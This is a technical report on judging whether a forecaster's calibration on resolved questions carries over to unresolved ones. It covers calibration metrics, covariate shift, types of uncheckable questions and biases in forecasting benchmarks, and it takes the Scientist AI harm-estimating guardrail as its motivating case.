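# Carrying calibration from questions that can be checked to questions that cannot

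## The problem: a predictor is checked on some questions and used on others

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen, so about 70% of the statements they put at 70% are true. Calibration can be checked only on resolved questions, meaning questions whose answers are known. But people often consult a forecaster because the answer they need will come too late or never. The target questions are the ones on which someone wants to rely on the forecaster. Whether calibration carries over from resolved questions to target questions is partly a statistical problem, and researchers in statistics and machine learning have worked on parts of it for decades, under names such as sample selection bias and distribution shift.

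Suppose a predictor (a person, a statistical model or an AI system) has forecast several hundred questions that settled within a year, about elections, prices, court rulings and the like. Events it gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and events it gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. A regulator now asks it for the probability that a new industrial chemical will cause serious harm within forty years, and it answers 3%. The record is some reason to take the 3% seriously, since a predictor that made up its numbers would be unlikely to have such a record. But it is a weaker reason than it looks, because the chemical question rests on thinner data, is probably harder, and has a far longer horizon, which is the time between a forecast and the date by which its question should settle. A predictor could do well on next year's elections and still give probabilities that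 are far off for slow chemical harm. If so, the regulator may not find out until the forty years are up.

### Why a guardrail needs probabilities that nobody can check in time

Scientist AI, a proposal for safer AI that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others are developing, depends on forecasts of this kind. It is a non-agentic predictor, which means it does not pursue goals of its own. It takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed using it as a guardrail on other AI systems. It would estimate how likely a candidate action is to cause harm and block the action if the estimate crosses a threshold.

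Some of the predictor's outputs are easy to score. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from the organisation building the system, gives the example of a 0.05 probability of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Anyone can look up the answer the next day. The same account has a toy example of the guardrail. A user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor assigns that a probability of 55%. It then assigns a 30% probability that releasing this figure would lead to an outcome the designers have marked as harmful, so the system withholds its answer.

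That decision depends on the 30%, and the system needs the number before anything has happened. Waiting does not help, because once the system has withheld the answer, nobody can observe what releasing it would have caused. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the guardrail's test as a comparison between the odds of harm if the output is released and the odds of harm if it is not, and at most one of those two cases ever happens.

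Other questions have no observable answer. Bengio and colleagues include agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs among these, since one can at best infer their probability. A guardrail will often have to judge what a user intends. Their case for the predictor's accuracy rests on formal assumptions about its data and training. They write that even if those assumptions hold, it is a separate question "not settled by our theorems" whether the predictor's ideal target, the probability that a finite body of data warrants, reflects the relevant hazards. Empirical evidence could therefore help, and the obvious kind is a track record, but a track record consists of resolved questions.

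### Measuring calibration and accuracy

An analyst usually starts with a calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability and plots, for each bin, the average forecast against the fraction of its questions that came true. For a calibrated forecaster the points lie on the diagonal, give or take chance. The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the picture into one number, the average distance from the diagonal with each bin counting in proportion to its size. If bin k holds n_k of the N questions, with average forecast f_k and observed frequency y_k, then

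ECE = Σ (n_k / N) · |f_k − y_k|.

The estimated ECE can be too high or too low. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster has put only 20 questions at 70%. The expected number of yeses is 14, but chance alone will typically move the count by about two, creating a gap of ten percentage points despite the perfect calibration. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) shows that the estimate tends to be too high on small test sets and falls as the set grows, and that this distortion is worst for well-calibrated models. Wide bins can make the estimate too low. If half the questions in a bin got 62% and came true 66% of the time, while the other half got 68% and came true 64% of the time, the two errors cancel and the bin's measured error is zero.

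The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score rewards calibration, but it also rewards telling apart the events that will happen from those that will not, and for a forecaster who uses only a few distinct probabilities the two parts separate exactly. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the formula, which in the present symbols (with one bin for each distinct forecast) is

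Brier = Σ (n_k / N) · (f_k − y_k)² + Σ (n_k / N) · y_k(1 − y_k).

The left sum is the calibration term, and the right sum is refinement, which is small when the bins have frequencies near 0 or 1. The formula holds because every question in a bin has the same forecast, so the mean squared error in that bin is the squared distance from the forecast to the bin's frequency plus the variance of the outcomes. *Calibeating* (2022) credits this split to Sanders in 1963 and Murphy in 1972.

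Neither term can be negative, so the calibration term is never larger than the Brier score, and any bound on the Brier score also bounds calibration error. The ECE is at most the square root of the Brier score, because an average gap never exceeds the square root of the average squared gap. A Brier score of 0.04, for instance, guarantees an ECE of at most 0.20. Gruber and Buettner prove the corresponding inequality for classifiers with any number of classes. A method that bounds average loss on the target questions therefore also bounds miscalibration on them. The bound can be very loose, though. A forecaster who says 50% for every flip of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, which by itself guarantees only that the ECE is at most 0.5.

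Calibration in this sense is an average over all the questions that got the same forecast, and those questions may have little in common. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) give an example in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*. Half the cases have a 90% chance of a yes, the other half have a 10% chance, and the forecaster says 50% to all of them. The calibration curve has a single point, which lies on the diagonal. But the forecaster ignores the difference between the two groups, which makes the Brier score 0.16 worse than it would be with forecasts of 90% and 10%. They call this difference in score the grouping term. It is one part of refinement, and the other part is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who uses all the features of a case. Recalibration adjusts the stated numbers afterwards, for example by replacing every 70% with 65%. It can shrink the calibration term,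 but it cannot by itself reduce the grouping term, because it treats all questions with the same forecast alike.

### Notation, covariate shift and support

The features of a question, written x, include its topic, its horizon, the amount of relevant data, and anything else an analyst records before the answer is known. The outcome Y is 1 or 0, and f(x) is the probability that the predictor states. The indicator R is 1 if the question has resolved and 0 if it has not. The resolved questions form the source. The share of questions with features x is p(x) in the source and q(x) in the target.

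In practice p(x) and q(x) will almost always differ, since short questions resolve sooner and people write more of them. A convenient assumption is that nothing else differs, so the chance of a yes given the features, P(Y = 1 | x), is the same in both pools. This condition is called covariate shift, which Kimura and Hino (2024) credit to Shimodaira (2000) in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Under covariate shift, for example, if one-year questions about court rulings resolve yes 80% of the time in the source, they also do so 80% of the time in the target, however rare they are there.

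The assumption can fail because x contains only the features that the analyst recorded. Two questions can match on all of those and still differ in something that matters, such as how hard an interested party is working to bring the event about. If an unrecorded factor like this is more common in one pool than in the other, P(Y = 1 | x) will differ between them. Kimura and Hino also state a closely related condition for records that come from a selection process. In terms of R, it is P(R = 1 | x, Y) = P(R = 1 | x), which means that among questions with the same features, whether a question has resolved must not depend on its answer.

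Assuming covariate shift also doesn't help where there are no resolved questions. The support of a pool is the set of feature values that can occur in it. For the regulator's predictor, the source contains horizons of up to one year, so a forty-year horizon lies outside its support, where p(x) is zero but q(x) is not. Even if P(Y = 1 | x) is the same in both pools, no resolved question provides an estimate of it at that horizon.

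### A record of 300 questions

This report uses a small invented example from here on. A predictor assigned a probability of 70% to each of 300 questions that have since resolved. The only recorded feature of each question is whether its horizon was short or long. 160 of the 200 short-horizon questions resolved yes, as did 50 of the 100 long-horizon questions.

| | Short horizon | Long horizon | All |
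|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions put at 70% | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Came true | 160 | 50 | 210 |
| Frequency | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Share of the source, p(x) | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| Share of the target, q(x) | 10% | 90% | 100% |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated by the usual measures. Of the 300, 210 came true, which is 70%, so the point on the calibration curve lies on the diagonal and the ECE is zero. The Brier score is 0.21, all of it refinement. The grouping term accounts for 0.02 of this, because the predictor said 70% for both kinds of question when one kind comes true 80% of the time and the other 50%. The remaining 0.19 is uncertainty that knowing the horizon would not remove. A reader who saw only the curve and the score could not tell that the predictor was too cautious on short horizons and much too confident on long ones.

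Sampling error does not explain the difference. With 100 questions, it would typically move the long-horizon frequency by about five percentage points, and the gap between the two rows of outcomes is thirty. For simplicity, we treat the frequencies in the table as exact.

Someone now wants to use the predictor on a set of target questions, and it gives each of them a 70% probability too. Of these questions, 10% have short horizons and 90% have long ones. Suppose "long" covers the same range of horizons as in the record, so that, unlike the forty-year chemical question, every kind of target question has resolved counterparts. In the record, 70% of the questions given a 70% probability came true. What fraction of the target questions should we expect to come true?

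## Sorting the target questions by whether and how they could be checked

Before calculating anything from the record of 300, an analyst should find out why the target questions are unanswered. If nobody has paid for the test that would settle them, the analyst can pay to have some of them tested and may not need the record at all. If they are about what would have happened had someone made a different choice, waiting will not answer them, and spending money may not either.

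Researchers who study how to reward forecasts that nobody can check usually list three obstacles: the truth may be "inaccessible, costly to access, or subjective" (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*). For calibration, "inaccessible" is too broad because it groups a forty-year forecast with a question about someone's private intentions. Sorting the target questions into seven types works better. The analyst can classify each one by asking the following questions in order and stopping at the first answer that settles the type.

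1. Is the statement true or false at all? If it is neither, the question is *indeterminate*.
2. Would careful people who knew all the relevant events agree on the answer? If they would not, the question is *disputed*.
3. Does the question suppose something that never comes about? If it does, it is *conditional*.
4. Could anyone observe the answer, or work it out from what they could observe? If nobody could, it is *unobservable*.
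5. Could someone pay to learn the answer before the decision? If so, the question is *costly*, and otherwise it is *late*.

One more check applies to every type. If publishing the forecast would change the answer, the question is also *self-affecting*.

The last column of the table gives P(R = 1 | x), the chance that a question with the same recorded features has a known answer by the time the analyst needs it.

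| Type | Example | Is there a fact to be calibrated to? | Could someone label a random sample? | Chance of resolution given the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Will this chemical cause serious harm within forty years? | Yes | Not before the decision | Moderate if earlier questions with the same horizon have come due; zero if the horizon is longer than the record |
| Costly | Would this published finding hold up if another laboratory repeated the experiment? | Yes | Yes, for a price | Tiny until someone pays, then whatever the payer chooses |
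| Disputed | Does this ceasefire count as a "permanent" peace? | Only a judge's verdict | Yes, with verdicts as labels | Tiny, because scorers discard such questions |
| Conditional | Would this answer have led to harm if the system had released it? | Debatable for a single case; across similar cases there is a frequency | Only by making the condition true at random | Zero if the condition never holds in similar cases; tiny or moderate if it sometimes does |
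| Unobservable | Does this user intend to hurt someone? | Yes | No, only stand-ins such as a confession | Zero |
| Indeterminate | Is red the best color? | No | No | Zero |
| Self-affecting | Will there be an outbreak, if the health agency publishes this forecast? | Yes, once the published number is fixed | Yes, by publishing and waiting | Moderate, counting only forecasts that someone published |

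### Why the chance of resolution decides the method

Suppose the target questions are the unresolved ones, and that among questions with the same features, whether a question has resolved does not depend on its answer. If half the questions of some kind have resolved, each resolved question stands in for one unresolved question. If 1% have resolved, each stands in for 99, and a couple of unusual outcomes can change the calibration estimate a lot. If none have resolved, there is no data for estimating calibration on questions of that kind.

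When a question type has a moderate chance of resolution, the analyst can reweight the resolved questions to match the target. When the chance is tiny, reweighting gives an unstable estimate, and it is usually better to obtain more answers if the type allows it. When the chance is zero, the analyst has to rely on bounds that allow for any answer, or on an argument that the same causes are at work in both pools.

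The column also depends on which features the analyst records. If x includes only the topic, the forty-year chemical question has the same features as a one-year question about chemicals, and its chance of resolution looks moderate. Once x includes the horizon, the chance is zero. For the same reason, x should also include the type.

### Paying for a random sample

For costly questions, the analyst can choose how likely each one is to be resolved. The analyst lists the target questions, draws some at random and pays for the answers to all of those. Every question is equally likely to be drawn, whatever its features or answer, so the sample differs from the rest of the list only by chance. This removes the selection problem for these questions, so the analyst does not have to assume covariate shift or even record any features.

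Sampling error remains. If a fraction y of n sampled questions come true, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(y(1 − y) / n).

With 100 labels and y near 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.05, or roughly ten percentage points either way. Halving the margin requires four times as many labels, so ±5 points requires about 385 and ±3 points about 1,070. The list's length hardly matters if the list is much longer than the sample. Each forecast level requires its own sample, so if 100 labels are used to check the target questions that the predictor put at 70%, a calibration curve with ten bins might require 1,000.

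Estimating the frequency of rare events takes far more labels. If none of 100 sampled questions is answered yes, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that the frequency is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 labels, and all of them would have to be "no".

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) ran an audit of this kind in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Their automated system wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and later looked up the answers. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the questions by hand, drawn uniformly at random. This took an average of 13 minutes per question, or about 22 hours in total, while the full set would have taken more than 300 hours. The expert found four errors, from which the researchers estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.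 They checked answers rather than a forecaster's probabilities, but the design would be the same for both.

Three of the 100 questions turned out to have no valid answer, in one case because a US government shutdown had halted the data collection. Dropping such questions reintroduces some selection. With three missing, the frequency among all 100 can differ from the frequency among the other 97 by at most three percentage points, but with thirty missing the difference could reach thirty points, and the audit would lose most of its value.

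The labels also have to be real answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took far longer than expected, so the researchers settled the bets at the market's final prices. Settling bets this way pays the traders, but it can't test calibration, because it compares forecasts with other forecasts.

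Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) deliberately make that comparison in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They reward forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate group, to encourage serious effort on questions that will never resolve. In their experiment, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes. But they could measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, so the result does not show whether the method produces accurate forecasts on questions that cannot be checked.

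### Questions that an audit cannot settle

People can know everything that happened and still disagree about the answer to a disputed question. In June 2026, a contract on the betting site Polymarket was in dispute because an interim agreement might not meet its requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). Scored records mostly leave out such cases. The forecasting site Metaculus does not score a question if it remains too unclear what happened, or if events overturn one of the question's key assumptions. *FOReCAst* (2025), a benchmark built from Metaculus questions, excludes ambiguous and subjectively resolved ones. These exclusions make the scores cleaner, but the resulting record has little bearing on target questions with vague terms.

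A conditional question cannot be scored if its condition is not met. Metaculus, for example, lets forecasters say how likely an event is if it rains today, and how likely if it does not. If it rains, the site annuls the second forecast and scores only the first. Forecasters can still build up a record over many such pairs, because it rains on some days and not on others. But when the condition depends on a decision, such as whether a guardrail withholds an answer, it may never hold for the cases of most interest. Srinivasan and colleagues note that markets meant to guide decisions have the same difficulty, and need every possible action to have some chance of being chosen. A guardrail could meet that requirement by releasing a few withheld answers at random. This might be acceptable for minor harms, but it obviously isn't for a toxin recipe.

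Even a forecaster with a good record on conditional questions may not be answering the question a decision-maker has in mind. Karger and colleagues imagine asking for the US death toll from COVID-19 with a mask mandate and without one. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. The forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on both questions, but a reader who took the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of the mandate would wrongly conclude that it increases deaths. If the condition is impossible, the conditional probability is undefined because it would be zero divided by zero, and Bengio and colleagues point out that any answer is then valid.

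Whether a question is unobservable depends on who is asking and what instruments they have. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. Anyone with the right telescope could then check what astronomers had only been able to infer, so questions need to be sorted again when instruments improve. While a question remains unobservable, Friedl and colleagues stress, developers cannot give an AI system direct feedback on its answers.

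Bengio and colleagues offer a partial substitute. A fixed prior and dataset determine mathematically whether the probability of a certain intention is below, say, 10%. A predictor can be right or wrong about that, though being right would show only that it had reasoned correctly from its data.

They suggest rewriting indeterminate statements so that they have a truth value. For example, "Red is the best color" becomes "Yoshua prefers the color red over others." Similarly, the claim that a certain person called torture wrong is true or false regardless of one's views on ethics. But the rewritten statement answers a different question, so a good record on what people say about torture is no evidence of calibration on whether torture is wrong.

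Self-affecting questions do resolve, but there may be no correct number to publish. Suppose a health agency acts only if the published probability of an outbreak is above 50%. If it acts, the chance of an outbreak is 10%, and if it does not, 80%. Any forecast up to 50% is then too low, and any forecast above 50% is too high. Bengio and colleagues require a published probability q to equal the probability of the event given that q is published. No number meets this requirement in the outbreak example, but in other cases several do. A forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of failing could start a run that makes the forecast accurate, even though a forecast of 2% would also have been accurate. Since both forecasts would be calibrated, choosing between them requires other criteria. In the system Bengio and colleagues propose, separate code makes that choice using explicit criteria that people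 can audit.

### Why most old long-range forecasts could not be scored

Late questions can in principle be checked by waiting. Many people in the 1960s and 1970s made forecasts about the year 2000, for example, and someone could now look up the answers. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for evaluations of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and commissioned a new one, but found it difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

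Many of the forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough. A 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not, because it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another 1964 forecast predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be true of quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

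In principle, naming a judge in advance can make almost any vague forecast checkable, because one can then forecast the judge's verdict. For example, a Metaculus question about a contested nuclear energy technology named two people to settle it, and three physicists to vote if the two disagreed. Muehlhauser thinks this approach is often too expensive. It also makes the forecast partly about the judges, who can be wrong.

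Other forecasts were precise, but the information needed to check them was missing. One from 1967 was that about 232 million people aged 14 and older would live in the United States by 2000. The commissioned study found two sources, which disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and older.

Most forecasters had also stated no probabilities, or had written only "possibly" or "likely". Calibration cannot be measured without numerical probabilities, even when every answer is known.

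The last main obstacle was the lack of a baseline, such as a simple trend extrapolation or a poll of educated people from the time of the forecast. Without one, an analyst can compute calibration but cannot tell whether the questions were hard. Predicting that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years takes no skill, and a record full of such questions would be a poor guide to performance on harder ones.

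Anyone starting a record today can avoid part of this by writing down a probability, a source that will settle the question, and a naive forecast for comparison. Vague wording is harder to avoid. Muehlhauser reports that most of his organisation's forecasts were imprecise because the factors that mattered most to a grant were impossible or impractical to state exactly. If that is typical, the long-range questions that people manage to score will tend to be about things easy to measure, such as population and fuel efficiency, and will under-represent what decision-makers most want to know.

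## Measuring how resolved questions differ from unresolved ones

If the long-range questions that people manage to score are mostly about things that are easy to measure, an analyst should be able to see this, and measure how large the difference is, by comparing a list of resolved questions with a list of target questions. The target list has to contain actual questions, such as those in a log of what users asked the predictor, because a general description like "chemical safety" has no features to compare.

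### Features to record

| Feature | What to write down | Why it could affect calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Days from the forecast to the due date | More can change before the answer arrives |
| Topic | A category from a fixed list, plus the question's type (late, costly and so on) | Predictors do better on some subjects than on others |
| Base rate | How often similar events happened in the past | A habit of leaning toward yes does more damage when the events are rare |
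| Available data | A rough count of the past observations or documents that bear on the question | Thin data leave more to guesswork |
| Number of forecasters | How many people forecast it publicly | The predictor may have copied a published crowd forecast |
| Precision of wording | Whether two readers agree on what would count as a yes | The predictor may have had a different event in view |
| Distance from past cases | An expert's rating, from 1 to 5, of how closely known cases resemble it | Skill on familiar cases may not extend to new ones |

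Each entry should describe the question as it stood at the time of the forecast. The horizon should therefore run to the due date even if the question resolved sooner, because whether a question resolves early often depends on its answer. The base rate should come from earlier events, not from how the questions on the list turned out. Raters of wording or distance should not know the answers, because an event tends to look more predictable once it has happened.

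A script can collect some of the data quickly. In *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*, Grilo (2023) used one to collect the topic tags, dates and numbers of forecasters for 5,335 questions on the forecasting site in about 20 minutes. Precision and distance need human judgement, so for a long record the analyst may have to rate only a random sample.

### Comparing the two lists

The obvious first step is to compare resolved and unresolved questions one feature at a time, such as the median horizon, the share of questions on each topic, and the spread of base rates. This shows where the two sets differ, but the differences are hard to combine into an overall measure. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when they test a diagnostic model on new patients. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015)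 compared groups of patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. One new group closely matched the original patients on symptoms, but fewer of its members had a clot (16% against 22%). A group seen in secondary care had clots about as often as the original patients (23%), but twice as many had cancer and far fewer had a swollen calf. It's hard to tell from these comparisons which of the two groups is closer to the original.

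They answered this with a membership model, a classifier that takes one patient's details and estimates which group the patient came from. The worse it does, the more alike the groups are. The c-statistic measures how often the classifier correctly ranks a random pair of patients, one from each group, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for complete separation. The classifier scored 0.56 for the group with matching symptoms and 0.68 for the secondary-care group.

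For forecasts, the classifier uses a question's features to estimate whether it comes from the resolved list or the target list. In the record of 300 questions the only feature is horizon, so the classifier ranks long questions as more likely to be targets. If one question is drawn at random from each list, the target question is long and the resolved one short with probability 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60, and the two have the same horizon with probability 0.37. The c-statistic counts ties as half, so it is 0.60 + 0.37/2, or about 0.78. These lists are therefore easier to tell apart than the patient groups were.

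The analyst should compute the c-statistic on questions held back from training, since a flexible classifier can separate even two pools drawn from the same distribution by memorising the training questions. It also helps to check which features separate the pools. If none of the target questions ever appeared on a forecasting site, the number of forecasters alone will push the c-statistic to 1, even if the questions differ in no other way. I would be inclined to leave such a feature out of the classifier and report it separately.

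A value near 0.5 is also less reassuring here than it was for the doctors. Debray and colleagues included the outcome in their membership model along with the symptoms. Target questions have no known outcomes, so the classifier can only compare p(x) with q(x) and will miss any difference in P(Y = 1 | x).

Even if a few target questions have since resolved, comparing scores on the two pools can mislead. In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, a test based on the change in a model's performance indicated a difference between populations when only the mix of patients had changed, and failed to detect that the predictors had become weaker when a more varied mix of patients hid the loss in performance.

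### Why the record is an unusual sample

Nobody can score a forecast until its question resolves, so platforms and benchmark builders favour questions that resolve soon. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in spring 2025. Most had horizons of one to eight weeks, and 64 were about domestic politics or geopolitics.

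Metaculus as a whole hosts long-range questions. In Grilo's data, the average time from publication to actual or scheduled resolution was 27.6 years, though a few very distant questions probably raise that average. But only 2,337 of the 5,335 questions had resolved by March 2023, and few of those had scores from long before resolution. Grilo found scores for 334 questions at one year before resolution, 57 at three years and 8 at five years.

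Question writers also choose questions whose answers will be clear. Bosse and colleagues started with 14,073 machine-written questions. AI agents rated each one for quality, ambiguity and whether another agent could look up the answer, and the researchers kept only those with the top rating on all three. After removing duplicates, they had 1,499 left, or 11% of the original set. Most of the questions were based on news articles, which the researchers note favours current affairs over science and technology.

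Question topics follow the interests of a site's users or the data that are easy to get. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examined ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions. Half of its 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. Of the 914 questions taken from Polymarket, 468 were about sports.

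Cleaning the data can also change the horizon. Researchers often drop questions that attracted few forecasters, to remove personal ones such as whether the question's author will lift weights today. Paleka and colleagues found that this also removes many reasonable questions, particularly those that resolve quickly. The remaining questions would therefore have somewhat longer horizons than the full set, contrary to the general tendency.

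Finally, sites annul ambiguous questions. Bosse and colleagues put the historical annulment rate at about 8% on Metaculus and estimate about 4% for their own set. Obscure questions may stay in the record with the wrong answer. One of theirs asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to certain sanctions lists, and the agents wrongly answered no after finding no news of it. The lack of a news report is poor evidence about a sanctions list, although it is good evidence that the United States has not attacked Greenland.

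### Questions written backwards from the news

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so some researchers have a language model write questions from recent news articles that someone could have asked before the events. This produces thousands of questions with known answers, but the model writes them from articles that already report what happened. In one such dataset, Paleka and colleagues found a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. They estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are ones nobody would have asked before the event, though they call this judgement subjective.

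News reports mostly cover things that happened, so the answer to an oddly specific question is probably yes. To test how well such cues predict answers, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the wording of questions, without any news. They tested it on later questions than those it was trained on, and balanced the yes/no questions so that a constant answer would be right half the time. The model got over 80% of the yes/no questions right, and up to 80% of questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. When they rebuilt the four-option set with a newer model and better prompts, DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 55%, still over twice the chance level. On ordinary questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, its accuracy was 55% and 59%.

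A predictor could earn a good record by using the same cues. They would be useless on target questions, because whoever writes a target question does not know the answer. An analyst can check for this by training a similarly weak model on the record. Accuracy slightly above what the model would get by always giving the same answer is not a concern, since wording also carries legitimate information about how common an event is. If the model reaches 80%, doing well on the record is little evidence of forecasting skill.

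Some questions are missing from these datasets for a related reason. If a company closes early in 2025, reporters stop writing about it, so no article prompts a question about its revenue that autumn. That question would have been sensible in 2024, and its answer would have been zero. Some dataset builders add copies of questions altered to have the opposite answer, which reduces the bias toward yes, but according to Paleka and colleagues, the questions remain too specific.

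### Accuracy by topic

A skewed mix of topics matters because predictors do better on some topics than on others. Grilo computed the mean Brier score of Metaculus's community forecasts in each of the site's categories. These means ranged from 0.037 at the 5th percentile to 0.300 at the 95th. The mean for the AI category was 0.230, compared with 0.151 for all questions.

Base rates explain some of this. Someone who forecasts the category's true base rate b on every question scores b(1 − b) on average, so a score of 0.037 takes no skill if about 4% of the questions resolve yes. Base rates cannot explain the 0.300, since always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Chance might explain it, because the average category had only 27 resolved questions. Scores also depend on which forecast is measured. On AI questions, Metaculus's track-record page listed 0.237 for the community forecast and 0.168 for a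 separate forecast that the site computes with its own algorithm.

Language models' accuracy and calibration also vary by topic. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, cut about 10,000 market questions down to 392 and tested four models on 25 from each of six topics, without web access. All four got between 84% and 88% of the geopolitics questions right, but only 40% to 56% of the finance questions. GPT-5's ECE ranged from 0.09 on geopolitics to 0.26 on sports. Adding news articles raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance from 40% to 68% but lowered DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment from 68% to 40%.

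The accuracy gap between geopolitics and finance is too large to be chance, but the calibration figures are less reliable, partly because chance alone inflates the ECE with only 25 questions per topic. The probabilities also seem faulty, since GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly and yet had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, each right answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, for an average of at most 0.34. The model probably sometimes reported its confidence in a "no", and the scoring treated that number as the probability of a "yes".

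*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) had far more data, with 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions and six models. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, the four Claude models had overall Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Scores varied several times more between topics than between those models, and the ranking of topics changed from model to model. Geopolitics was the best topic for Claude Opus 4.1 (0.102) and the worst for its successor, Opus 4.6 (0.229). That comparison rests on 34 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could account for much of the difference. Categories with few questions are common in this work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 prediction-market questions, and some categories had between one and four.

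Newer models have since outscored all of these, so the scores are dated. The instability is a reason not to use a ranking of easy and hard topics from another predictor, or even from an earlier version of the same one.

### Recognising which outcomes are predictable

Topic is a crude feature, and directly judging how predictable a question is might work better. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and models can make that judgement. They built 405 tasks from physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025, each giving an experiment's set-up and leaving the result to be predicted. Fifteen language models and a separate group of experts, each working in their own field, answered the tasks and rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment.

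Overall accuracy was similar, at 14% to 26% for the models and about 20% for the experts. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the tasks they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, though they too did better on the tasks that the experts considered feasible.

This supports the last row of the table of features. An expert can rate a target question today, without knowing its answer, and the analyst can then compare ratings across the two lists. The predictor's own confidence looks like a poor substitute, although anyone auditing a current model should repeat the test. The study measured right and wrong answers, not probabilities, so a low rating suggests low accuracy but not necessarily miscalibration. The predictor could still be calibrated if it gave hard questions suitably cautious probabilities.

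Accuracy also depended on the form of the question. Gemini 3 Pro got 36% of the multiple-choice questions right but 13% of those asking for a number. When the researchers removed the options from multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell for essentially every model family. A track record on multiple-choice questions may therefore overstate how accurate a predictor will be on open-ended ones.

### Why the direction of the bias is uncertain

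Most of the differences so far suggest that target questions are harder, since they tend to have longer horizons, thinner data, vaguer wording and fewer close precedents. But some differences suggest that they are easier. Bosse and colleagues selected questions on which more research and better judgement should help, and aimed to avoid base rates near 0% or 100%. By contrast, many of the requests a guardrail screens would be ordinary and almost certainly harmless. Grilo also points out that longer-lived questions on Metaculus resolve yes somewhat less often, which makes a low Brier score easier to get.

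A predictor can still be worse calibrated on easier questions. Suppose it assigns a 3% probability to a kind of harm that happens 0.3% of the time. Its Brier score would be about 0.004, better than any score in this section, even though it overstated the risk tenfold.

A predictor's average forecast matters too. In the tests by Bosse and colleagues, the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved yes. With the same averages on target questions, the overestimate would be much larger if the true answer were yes for 10% of them and would nearly vanish if it were yes for 40%.

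The classifier cannot show whether calibration carries over to unresolved questions, because it does not use outcomes. If 90% of the long-horizon questions in the record of 300 had come true instead of 50%, the predictor's forecast of 70% would have been too low for them rather than too high, but the c-statistic would still be 0.78.

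## Removing the bias from questions that resolve early

One difference between resolved and unresolved questions depends on their answers and needs its own correction. "Will X happen by 2036?" can resolve yes on any day before the deadline, but it can resolve no only when the deadline arrives. In a record collected in 2029, every question of this kind that has already resolved will have resolved yes.

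Suppose a predictor gave each of 1,000 events a 30% chance of happening within ten years and was exactly right, and that the risk is constant over time. Each event has a 0.7 chance of not happening by year ten, so its chance of not happening by year three is 0.7^0.3, or about 0.899. After three years, about 101 of the questions have resolved yes and the other 899 are still open.

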